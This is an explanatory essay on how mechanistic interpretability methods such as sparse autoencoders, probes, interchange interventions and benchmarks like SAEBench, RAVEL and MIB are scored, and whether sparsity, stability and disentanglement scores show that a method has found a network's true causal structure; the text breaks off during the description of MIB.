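# Proxy benchmarks for interpretability methods: do sparsity, stability and disentanglement show that the causal structure is right?

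## Background: what interpretability methods claim to find

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, and training then sets its millions or billions of numerical weights. Anyone with access to the network can read every weight, but a list of weights explains very little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a mechanism as the organisation of internal states and transformations that together produce a particular behaviour. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, where researchers hope that knowing the mechanism would let them predict and control a system in situations that no test covered. They can do this only if the mechanism they find is the one the network really has.

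### Activations, features and superposition

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer represents each piece of text (a *token*) as a vector, and its layers update that vector one after another. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Both add their output to a running vector, the *residual stream*. Writing $h_{\ell-1}$ for the vector that enters layer $\ell$, and leaving out normalisation,

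$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The numbers that arise inside the network on a given input are its *activations*. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed.

The obvious thing to try is to interpret each entry of an activation vector, each *neuron*, on its own. This works for some neurons, but many respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual remedy is to look at directions, that is, weighted combinations of neurons. Word embeddings gave a famous early example: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen", as though gender had a direction of its own. The *linear representation hypothesis* generalises the idea. An activation $x$ is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions,

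$$x \approx \sum_j a_j f_j,$$

where $f_j$ is the direction for concept $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly that concept is present. A *feature* is a direction, or more generally a variable, that the network itself uses.

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. In *superposition*, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, since a readout along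 one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours. The interference causes little error when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A rule that takes a positive $h$ to mean $f_1$ is present and a negative $h$ to mean $f_2$ is present fails only when both are present and cancel out. With $p = 0.01$, this rule recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature, whereas the best linear readout recovers 50%, however rare the features are. So a weak result from a linear readout does not show that a feature is missing.

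Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. It predicts neurons that respond to several concepts, but such neurons can also arise without it. For example, if two features are stored at right angles across two neurons, and both directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features even though there are as many neurons as features. Barez and colleagues also list a fair amount of evidence that some representations are not linear, and they treat linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

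### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of many rare features, one might hope to recover the features by undoing the sum. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that attempts this. Researchers record activations at one location in the network under study and train the SAE to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes how strongly each dictionary entry fires, and a decoder adds the directions up:

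$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$, together with its column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, is a *latent*: one unit with a rule for when it fires and a direction that it writes. Much of the literature calls latents "features" as well, which blurs the difference between an estimate and the thing it estimates. Training minimises, on average over the recorded activations,

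$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the latent values and so favours solutions in which most of them are zero. Researchers want a low L0, the average number of latents active on one input. But a count has zero slope almost everywhere, which gives gradient-based training no signal, so they penalise the sum of sizes instead. They also fix the length of each decoder column at 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the output, by halving every latent value and doubling every column.

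Take a two-dimensional activation $x = (2.2, 1.6)$ and a dictionary of three latents that write the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Let the encoder's rows be $(1, -0.75)$, $(0, 1.25)$ and $(-1, 0.5)$, with all biases zero. Before the ReLU the three values are $1$, $2$ and $-1.4$; after it they are $1$, $2$ and $0$. The decoder returns

$$1 \cdot (1, 0) + 2 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6).$$

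Two latents have rewritten the activation exactly, and the loss is $3\lambda$.

Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents, or 32 per activation dimension, on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They set L0 between 80 and 320. Many newer designs change how the SAE enforces sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latent values on each input and sets the rest to zero, a BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of $k$ per input across a batch, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

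### Circuits and interventions

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how one part of the network acts on another. To learn that, researchers look for a *circuit*, a subgraph of the network's computation whose nodes are components (attention heads, MLPs) or features, and whose edges carry information between them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a well-known case in which a language model receives a prompt about Dallas, a feature for "Texas" becomes active, and the model answers "Austin". A graph of which features contributed to which suggests a path through "Texas". The graph is a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the "Texas" feature and the answer changes accordingly.

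The intervention matters because a network can hold information that it does not use. The standard tools for finding information include the *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested what a successful probe implies, using networks that learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. In the simplest architecture, which adds up word vectors, a probe for tense still reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a network trained on an ordinary sample of the same size and 50% for guessing.

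A flexible probe may learn to compute the property itself, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes, but that is probably not the main explanation here. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same architecture from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, accuracy on tense fell from 84% to 60%, so most of the information had come from the pretrained vectors. These were small networks from before the transformer era, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Probing measures whether information is available, not whether the network uses it, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats as well established.

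Interventions get at use directly. An *ablation* removes a part, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, and checks whether the output changes. An *interchange intervention* replaces part of the network's state on one input with the state it takes on another input. This second procedure can tell rival accounts of the same part apart. Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a + b + c$, and some part $P$ in a middle layer may carry the partial sum $a + b$. On the input $(1, 2, 3)$ the network outputs 6, and on $(4, 5, 9)$ it outputs 18. Now run it on $(1, 2, 3)$, but give $P$ the state it had on $(4, 5, 9)$:

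- If $P$ carries $a + b$, the output should be $9 + 3 = 12$.
- If $P$ carries $b + c$, the output should be $1 + 14 = 15$.
- If nothing downstream depends on $P$, the output stays at 6.

A probe could read $a + b$ from $P$ in any of these cases, provided the information happens to be there.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides a formal language for such tests. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function, called its mechanism, that computes its value from the values of the others. A variable $Y$ is a *parent* of $X$ if, for at least one setting of the other variables, changing $Y$ alone changes the value that $X$'s mechanism returns. Both a network and a hand-written algorithm are causal models in this sense. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network when parts of the network can be matched to variables of the algorithm so that matching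 interventions on the two have matching effects. In practice the match is partial, so researchers report how often interchange interventions have the effect the algorithm predicts (interchange intervention accuracy) or how well a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated (faithfulness).

### Three claims about causal structure

Saying that a method finds "the correct causal structure" can cover three claims. The first is that it finds the right features, so the latents write the directions that the network uses and fire when those features are present. The second is that it identifies the right variables, so each part plays the role in the computation that the account gives it. For example, a direction may fire on every text about Texas, but if the network uses it only to choose local vocabulary, it would be wrong to describe its role as looking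 up the state's capital. The third is that it finds the right connections, which are the facts about which part acts on which, or in the terms of Geiger and colleagues, which variables are parents of which.

An account can have all the features right and the connections wrong. Imagine two networks that answer the Dallas question. In the first, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" activates "Austin". In the second, "Dallas" activates "Texas" and "Austin" separately, so the answer does not depend on "Texas". Suppose the three features have the same directions in both networks, and the activations are identical on every prompt. An SAE that recovers the features of one network then also recovers those of the other, including when each feature is active. But setting "Texas" to zero while leaving "Dallas" unchanged removes "Austin" only in the first network. No score that depends only on recorded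 activations can distinguish the two networks, because their recordings are identical.

Something similar also happens in trained systems. A *transcoder* is similar to an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from its input, so it models a computation rather than a representation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that returns the absolute value of each input. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a unit dedicated to that input, although the layer has no such unit. This required both repetition and pressure towards sparsity, because memorising the repeated input reduced the number of active units. Olah presents the note as preliminary and expresses low confidence throughout.

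*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports an error closer to the Dallas case. A cross-layer transcoder lets a unit in one layer write directly to all later layers. When applied to a small network built to compute a logical formula, such transcoders represented a multi-step computation as a sum of single-step shortcuts, while still matching the network's output.

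Shi and colleagues use a finer scale, with six levels of claim about a feature, ranging from "some decoder can predict it" to "the account predicts interventions it was not fitted to". They also hold that recovering a direction does not establish how the network uses it.

### Why the scores are proxies

Checking any of these claims directly requires the *ground truth*, a correct description of the model in terms of features and variables. Nobody has this for a language model. Researchers can inspect and change every activation, but training leaves no record of such a description. Features are also hard to define. Elhage and colleagues wanted a definition that counts "cat" and "car" as features but excludes the mixture "cat + car". They provisionally defined features as properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they conceded that this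 is slightly circular.

Researchers therefore evaluate methods with *proxy metrics*, measurable scores used to estimate how well a method recovers the true mechanism. These include L0, reconstruction accuracy, agreement between repeated training runs, and success in changing one attribute of the output while leaving others alone. SAEBench, the standard suite for SAEs, includes several of them. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that a score can be repeatable and good at telling SAEs apart while measuring the wrong thing, because an arbitrary but repeatable function of the latents would have both properties.

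A good score is *necessary* for correctness if every correct answer gets one, in which case a bad score rules an answer out. A good score proves that an answer is correct only if it is *sufficient*, meaning that only correct answers get one.

Suppose the network built the activation $(2.2, 1.6)$ from the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. A rival dictionary might instead contain one latent that points along $(2.2, 1.6)$. On this input, the rival would reconstruct the activation just as exactly and score better on sparsity, with one active latent instead of two and a penalty of about $2.72\lambda$ instead of $3\lambda$, even though the network didn't build the activation that way. Over a whole dataset, the rival gains only if the two features often occur together in roughly these proportions, as some concepts in ordinary text presumably do.

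Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard benchmarks may be necessary but is not sufficient. Passing is not always necessary, though. If a network uses some features on nearly every input, a correct dictionary will have a higher L0, and so score worse on sparsity, than an incorrect one that leaves them out. Passing a test is still evidence to the degree that wrong answers would have failed it, which has to be worked out for each metric. Whether any combination of scores could be sufficient depends on *identifiability*, which means that only one answer satisfies the criteria, given the data and the assumptions.

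## How sparse autoencoders are scored

An SAE can be sparser than the correct dictionary and reconstruct equally well, so researchers have added scores for other properties. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gathers eight scores into one suite. One of them, RAVEL, tests whether intervening on latents can change a single fact about a city or a person, such as the country Paris is in, without changing the others.

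### Sparsity and reconstruction

More active latents make reconstruction easier, so a reconstruction score means little without the corresponding L0. Researchers usually train several SAEs of one design at different sparsities and plot reconstruction against L0. A design does better if its curve is higher at the same L0.

SAEBench measures reconstruction by squared error and by *loss recovered*, which depends on how well the network predicts text when it runs on the SAE's output:

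$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Here $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the network's ordinary loss on predicting the next token, $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace it. With invented losses of 2.0, 2.5 and 12.0, the score is $(2.5 - 12)/(2 - 12) = 0.95$. This is nearly perfect, even though a rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.5 makes a language model much worse. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even poor reconstructions score well. Their autoencoder, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

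They added in a footnote that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction is not always an improvement. An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could have a latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly but explain nothing, because each latent would represent a whole activation rather than a part of one. In two dimensions, 360 latents spaced one degree apart already come close to perfect reconstruction. The nearest latent is at most half a degree off, so the squared error is below 0.01% of the activation's squared length. The number of latents needed grows exponentially with the dimension, so no real SAE gets near this limit, but widening a dictionary at a fixed L0 brings it closer.

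### Scores that depend on when latents fire

*Automated interpretability* measures whether a model can use a short description of a latent to predict when it fires. SAEBench samples 1,000 latents. For each one, a language model (GPT-4o mini) reads texts on which the latent fires, with the relevant tokens highlighted, and writes a description. A judge model receives the description and 14 unlabelled texts: ten chosen at random, two on which the latent fires most strongly, and two sampled in proportion to how strongly it fires. The score is the judge's accuracy in picking the texts on which the latent fires.

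A judge that always answered "none" would be right on about ten of the 14 texts, or 71%, so a score of 80% is only about nine points better. Descriptions that are too broad can also score well. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" did well on an earlier automated score. Ten random texts will seldom contain "stop" in another context, so SAEBench's test would probably miss the error too.

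*Sparse probing* starts from a concept that people have labelled, such as whether a text is in French. The procedure averages each latent's value over the tokens of a text and then ranks the latents by

$$s_i = |\bar z_i^{\,+} - \bar z_i^{\,-}|,$$

where $\bar z_i^{\,+}$ is the average value of latent $i$ over the training texts with the concept and $\bar z_i^{\,-}$ its average over those without it. A logistic regression then predicts the label from the top $k$ latents alone, and the score is its accuracy on new texts. SAEBench uses 35 such tasks from five datasets, with $k$ equal to 1, 2 or 5. High accuracy at $k = 1$ means that a single latent tracks the concept. For comparison, the best single entry of the raw activation vector gives about 65% in the middle of Gemma-2-2B.

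The maintainers later added a variant, *sae-probes*, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. The new datasets come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) and include harder tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence entails another. The variant also penalises large regression weights and sets the strength of that penalty by cross-validation, so the result depends less on how the experimenter configures the probe.

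Neither probing nor automated interpretability uses the directions that latents write. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent fired as before but wrote another latent's direction. This made the SAE useless as a description of what the activations contain, but its scores barely changed. Automated interpretability stayed at 0.790, sae-probes at 0.881, and ordinary sparse probing went from 0.858 to 0.857.

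### Feature absorption

Sparsity pressure can keep a general latent from firing wherever a more specific one fires. For example, an SAE might have a latent for "starts with S" that fires on most such words but not on "short", because the latent for "short" represents the first letter instead. Researchers call this *feature absorption*, and SAEBench measures it on the first letters of words.

For each letter, the procedure trains an ordinary probe on the network's activations and treats its direction $p$ as the true direction of the feature. Sparse probing then finds the main latent for the letter. Further latents join it as long as each one raises the probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by more than 0.03. On every word that the ordinary probe classifies correctly, the procedure compares how much of the letter direction the main latents supply with how much other latents supply. Latent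 $i$, with value $z_i$ and direction $d_i$, contributes $z_i\, d_i \cdot p$. Suppose the activation for "short" has a component of 10 along $p$, the "starts with S" latent contributes 2, and the "short" latent contributes 6. The main latent falls short of 10, so the word counts as a case of absorption, with a score of

$$\frac{6}{6 + 2} = 0.75.$$

A word without absorption scores 0. SAEBench averages over words and reports 1 minus the average, so that higher is better.

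An earlier version of the metric also measured whether ablating the absorbing latent affected the network's performance on a spelling task. Karvonen and colleagues dropped that part because ablation stops having an effect in later layers, once the network has moved the letter information to another token. Their version works at every layer, but it gives no evidence that the network uses these latents.

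### Removing gender from a profession classifier

*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) measures how well an experimenter can take one concept out of a classifier by ablating a few latents. The idea comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), in which a person inspects the latents that influence a classifier and ablates those that look irrelevant to its task. On a set of professional biographies, some influential latents fired on medical or academic terms, and others on "he" or on female names. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the selection. For professors and nurses, the procedure is:

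1. Build a biased training set that contains only male professors and female nurses, and a balanced test set that contains all four combinations.
2. Train a linear classifier on the biased set to predict profession. Gender predicts profession perfectly there, so the classifier picks up both.
3. Train a separate probe for gender, with direction $p$, and give each latent the attribution $(d_i \cdot p)(\bar z_i^{\,+} - \bar z_i^{\,-})$, where $\bar z_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar z_i^{\,-}$ are its average values on the two genders.
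4. Set the $n$ latents with the largest absolute attributions to zero, and run the biased classifier on the balanced set.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

$$S_{\mathrm{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}.$$

Here $A_{\mathrm{base}}$ and $A_{\mathrm{abl}}$ are the biased classifier's accuracies before and after the ablation, and $A_{\mathrm{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession without the bias.

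A toy example shows what the score rewards. Suppose an SAE has four latents, with decoder directions $(1, 0)$ for "professor", $(-1, 0)$ for "nurse", $(0, 1)$ for "man" and $(0, -1)$ for "woman". Profession latents fire at strength 1 and gender latents at strength 2. The biased training set contains only male professors, with activation $(1, 2)$, and female nurses, with activation $(-1, -2)$. The maximum-margin classifier computes $x_1 + 2x_2$ and predicts "professor" when the result is positive.

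| Biography | Activation | Output before ablation | Output after ablating "man" and "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | $(1, 2)$ | 5: professor | 1: professor |
| Female professor | $(1, -2)$ | −3: nurse (wrong) | 1: professor |
| Male nurse | $(-1, 2)$ | 3: professor (wrong) | −1: nurse |
| Female nurse | $(-1, -2)$ | −5: nurse | −1: nurse |

With the gender probe along $(0, 1)$, the "man" and "woman" latents each have an attribution of 2, and the profession latents have 0. Ablating the two gender latents raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, which gives a score of 1.

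An SAE could instead have one latent per combination, such as "male nurse". It would be sparser, reconstructing the same activations exactly with one active latent instead of two. But all four latents would have the same attribution to gender, and ablating all of them would erase profession too. The classifier's accuracy would then be 50%, which is chance, and the score would be 0.

SCR penalises the kind of merging that sparsity rewards, but the four activations don't show which SAE is right. If the network had a "male nurse" feature, the SAE with combined latents would be correct and still score 0. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that SCR is based on the assumption that an SAE should separate the concepts people find natural, and that the network may not represent those concepts.

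SCR is also a limited test of the language model's causal structure, because its ablations change the output of a classifier that the experimenters trained, and the rest of the model never runs. An SAE could get a perfect score even if the model's later layers ignored gender entirely.

Real scores are well below 1 and depend on $n$. For a public SAE with about 16,000 latents, Chanin measured an average score of 0.29 with 10 latents ablated, 0.41 with 50 and 0.30 with 500.

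### Targeted probe perturbation and unlearning

SCR requires two labels that can be correlated with each other, which few datasets have. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) extends the idea to any dataset with several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. The procedure trains one probe per class, finds the latents most relevant to each class, ablates them, and measures how much every probe suffers. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the ablation of class $i$'s latents. Written in terms of drops in accuracy, the score is

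$$S_{\mathrm{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

If ablating each class's latents lowers the accuracy of that class's probe by 20 percentage points and that of every other probe by 2, the TPP score is 0.18. Like SCR, TPP measures effects on probes, not on the network's own output.

The *unlearning* metric runs the network with an edit that is meant to make it fail multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology while it still answers questions on unrelated subjects. The procedure discards latents that fire too often on ordinary Wikipedia text and keeps the 10 or 20 that fire most often on the biology text. Whenever one of these latents fires, its value is set to a negative number between −25 and −200. SAEBench tries several settings, keeps those that preserve at least 99% accuracy on the unrelated questions, and reports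 the lowest biology accuracy among them.

This is evidence that the latents can affect behaviour on one subject. But the intervention sets the latents to negative values, which a ReLU never outputs, so it puts the network in a state it would not otherwise reach. The network may fail the biology questions because the intervention disrupts how it handles any text about biology, rather than because the latents hold the knowledge.

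### What a high value supports

The table compares each score with the claims about features, variables and connections. Some scores give evidence only about when latents fire, not about the directions they write.

| Score | What a high value supports | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered at low L0 | A few latents at a time preserve most of what later layers need | Whether any single latent matches a feature; variables; connections |
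| Automated interpretability | Features (firing only): latents fire on texts that a short description picks out | Directions; variables; connections |
| Sparse probing and sae-probes | Features (firing only): one or a few latents track a labelled concept | Directions; whether the network uses the concept; connections |
| Absorption | Features: first-letter latents fire wherever a probe finds the letter | All other concepts; variables; connections |
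| SCR | Features: a few latents carry most of what a probe reads as gender or sentiment | Whether the network separates these concepts; variables; connections |
| TPP | Features: different classes rely on different latents | Whether the network separates these classes; variables; connections |
| Unlearning | Features, and weakly variables: the latents can affect answers about biology | Which step of the computation they perform; connections |

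The last column mentions connections in every row because none of these procedures measures the effect of one latent on another.

### Results across 200 autoencoders

To compare designs, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs used seven architectures: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-Annealing and Matryoshka. Their dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and their L0 ranged from roughly 20 to 1,000. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

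A *Matryoshka* SAE contains nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest dictionary can therefore hold general concepts, while the larger ones add detail. The nesting constraint makes reconstruction somewhat worse. In the largest dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, at L0 below 100, Matryoshka came fifth of the seven SAE types on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated.

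At L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues put the advantage at 30–40% on SCR and absorption, where it was clearest. The ranking of other designs also depended on the metric. P-Annealing consistently beat Gated on absorption, while Gated recovered more of the loss.

Dictionary size has a similar effect. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every architecture. Absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR got worse for most designs but generally improved for Matryoshka. The SCR decline in designs without nesting persisted when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of ablated latents from 5 to 500, which suggests that it didn't occur simply because ablating 20 latents removes a smaller share of a larger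 dictionary. They suspect that wider dictionaries split a concept into many narrow latents, so no small set captures all of it.

These results make it hard to defend reconstruction at a given L0 as a general measure of quality. If SAE A beats SAE B on reconstruction and B beats A on SCR, the two scores cannot both rank the SAEs by how well they recover the true features. The disagreement does not show which score is wrong, and the newer scores are not necessarily right. SCR and TPP are closely related, but SAEs with L0 above 400 did best on TPP and not on SCR. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR was also absent in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics only weakly. When Chanin tested SCR and TPP on synthetic data with known features, both were poor measures of how well the SAEs recovered those features.

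### The case for many tasks

Karvonen and colleagues argue that, without a known truth or a single ideal metric, the best available option is to test an SAE on many properties that users care about, since one score can hide a failure that another exposes. They don't claim that any of these scores measures correctness. In *SAEBench* (2024), which announced the first release, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues called performance on downstream tasks "a robust signal of usefulness". They also refuse to combine the scores into one number, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

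That first release shows that a single score can mislead. It reported that the older ReLU design had less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU, and presented this as a hidden drawback of optimizing for reconstruction. After improving the training of the ReLU SAEs, the same researchers found that ReLU had the most absorption of all. They believe the original SAEs had scored well because many of their latents were dead (they never fired).

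Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if SAEs really advance understanding, they should help with some real task that is hard to fake, and help more than simpler methods do. They tested this on Gemma-2-9B with their 113 datasets. For each dataset they chose the best of five ordinary probing methods on validation data, then chose again with SAE-based probes added to the options. With plenty of balanced data, they selected SAE probes on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. Scarce or unbalanced data gave similar results. With mislabelled data or shifted inputs, plain logistic regression on the raw activations did better than SAE probes. Karvonen and colleagues also report that simpler methods beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks, so a leading score may only mean that an SAE is better than other SAEs.

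It is less clear what such a failure implies about correctness. A probe trained on labels can combine whatever directions help with the task, so even a perfectly correct dictionary need not improve on it. A dictionary that merges distinct features might also predict labels very well. Still, it would be surprising if a method gave a true account of the network and never helped with anything.

Some of the tasks also overlap, so their scores are not fully independent evidence. SCR and TPP use the same two datasets, one of professional biographies and one of Amazon reviews, which are among the five used for the original sparse probing score. All three scores rely on linear probes and on concepts that people chose in advance. An SAE that suits those concepts will tend to do well on all three, whether or not the network uses them.

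## How intervention-based benchmarks score causal claims

Most of the scores above depend on when latents fire, or on how a separate probe reacts to them. An intervention-based benchmark changes part of the network's state and compares the network's own output with a prediction. This tests more directly what role each part plays and which parts affect which others. The two main benchmarks of this kind are RAVEL, which is also one of the eight scores in SAEBench, and MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores both circuits and variables.

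### RAVEL: change one attribute, keep the rest

When a language model processes "Paris", the city's country, continent and language are all available in its internal state. The *RAVEL* dataset (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can find the part of that state that holds one of these attributes separately from the others. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of its 3,552 cities has six attributes: country, language, latitude, longitude, timezone and continent.

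Suppose a method proposes a feature for "continent". The experimenter runs the network on "Tokyo is a large city" and records the feature's value. The experimenter then runs the network on "Paris is in the continent of", replacing the feature's value with the one recorded for Tokyo. The network's answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The same swap on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

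Write $y_F(x, x')$ for the network's answer to prompt $x$ when feature $F$ takes the value it has on prompt $x'$. The prompt $x_A$ asks for attribute $A$ of entity $E$, and $x'$ mentions another entity $E'$. The two scores are

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \Pr\big[\,y_F(x_A, x') = A_{E'}\,\big], \qquad \mathrm{Iso}(A) = \operatorname*{mean}_{B \neq A}\,\Pr\big[\,y_F(x_B, x') = B_E\,\big],$$

where $A_{E'}$ is the correct value of $A$ for $E'$ and $B_E$ the correct value of $B$ for $E$. The final score, Disentangle, is the average of the two.

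Two useless interventions show how to read it. Swapping everything the network knows about the city would give a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0. An intervention with no effect would give a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1. If the two cities differ on every attribute, both score 0.5, so only the range above 0.5 indicates separation. (Neither is the same as a featurizer with random directions, which Korznikov and colleagues tested on RAVEL later.)

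### Learning which part to swap

RAVEL needs a method that names a part of the activation to swap. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns that part from examples of what the swap should do. The experimenter picks a location, such as the residual stream at layer 16 over the last token of the city's name, and a number of dimensions $k$. DAS then learns $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix $R$. If $h_b$ is the activation on the original prompt and $h_c$ the activation on the other prompt, the intervention replaces $h_b$ with

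$$h_b + RR^{\top}(h_c - h_b).$$

This changes the component of $h_b$ inside the subspace to match that of $h_c$ and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. For example, if $h_b = (3, 1)$, $h_c = (1, 5)$ and the subspace is the single direction $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, the components along $r$ are 2.6 and 4.6, so the intervention adds $2r$ to $h_b$ and gives $(4.2, 2.6)$. The component along the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ is 1.8 both before and after the swap.

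Training uses gradient descent to adjust $R$ so that the network's answer after the swap matches the answer the hypothesis predicts as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed. Plain DAS trains only for Cause. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version that also trains for Iso.

*Masking* keeps a given set of coordinates and learns which of them to swap. Each coordinate $i$ gets a number $m_i$, and its new value is a mixture of the old one and the counterfactual one:

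$$\big(1 - \sigma(m_i/T)\big)\,h_{b,i} + \sigma(m_i/T)\,h_{c,i}.$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Lowering the temperature $T$ during training pushes each coordinate towards being either fully swapped or fully kept, and a penalty discourages large masks. The coordinates can be neurons, principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most) or the latents of an SAE. With SAE latents, the method uses labels only to select latents, not to train the SAE, so the score depends on whether SAE training happened to produce latents that match the variable.

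On Llama2-7B, with cities and other entities that the methods had not seen in training, multi-task DAS scored 60.1%, plain DAS 56.5%, masked neurons 52.2% and an SAE 48.6%. Replacing the full activation scored 40.5%. With familiar entities in new prompts, multi-task DAS scored 65.6% and the SAE 46.8%. The SAE scored about as well as an intervention that does nothing, although its score may combine some real successes with some damage. The SAE was also small by later standards, with 16,384 latents and 100,000 Wikipedia training sentences per type of entity. Huang and colleagues selected its latents with a linear classifier, which detects information rather than causal effect. An SAE also reconstructs activations imperfectly, so it changes them even before any swap.

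Some pairs of attributes were hard to separate with any of the five supervised methods, notably country and language, and latitude and longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. Huang and colleagues treat the difficult pairs as evidence about how the network organises its knowledge, and they warn that a feature with both Cause and Iso equal to 1 may not exist.

RAVEL can penalize a correct feature, which complicates its use as a test of correctness. Suppose the network works out a city's language from its country. Setting a correct "country" feature to Japan should then also change the language answer to "Japanese", but Iso would count this as a failure. A method could score better by finding a later point that affects only the country answer, even though that point plays a smaller part in the network's computation.

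### Scoring a hypothesised variable

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, in *MIB*, extended this kind of test in 2025 to other tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. In the benchmark's causal variable track, the organisers supply an algorithm $H$ that solves the task, with a named variable $X$. An entrant supplies a location in the network $N$, a featurizer (a function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates) and the set of coordinates $\Pi$ said to hold $X$. The score is interchange intervention accuracy over pairs of a base input $b$ and a counterfactual input $c$:

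$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\mathbf{1}\Big[\,N_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b) = H_{X \leftarrow X(c)}(b)\,\Big].$$

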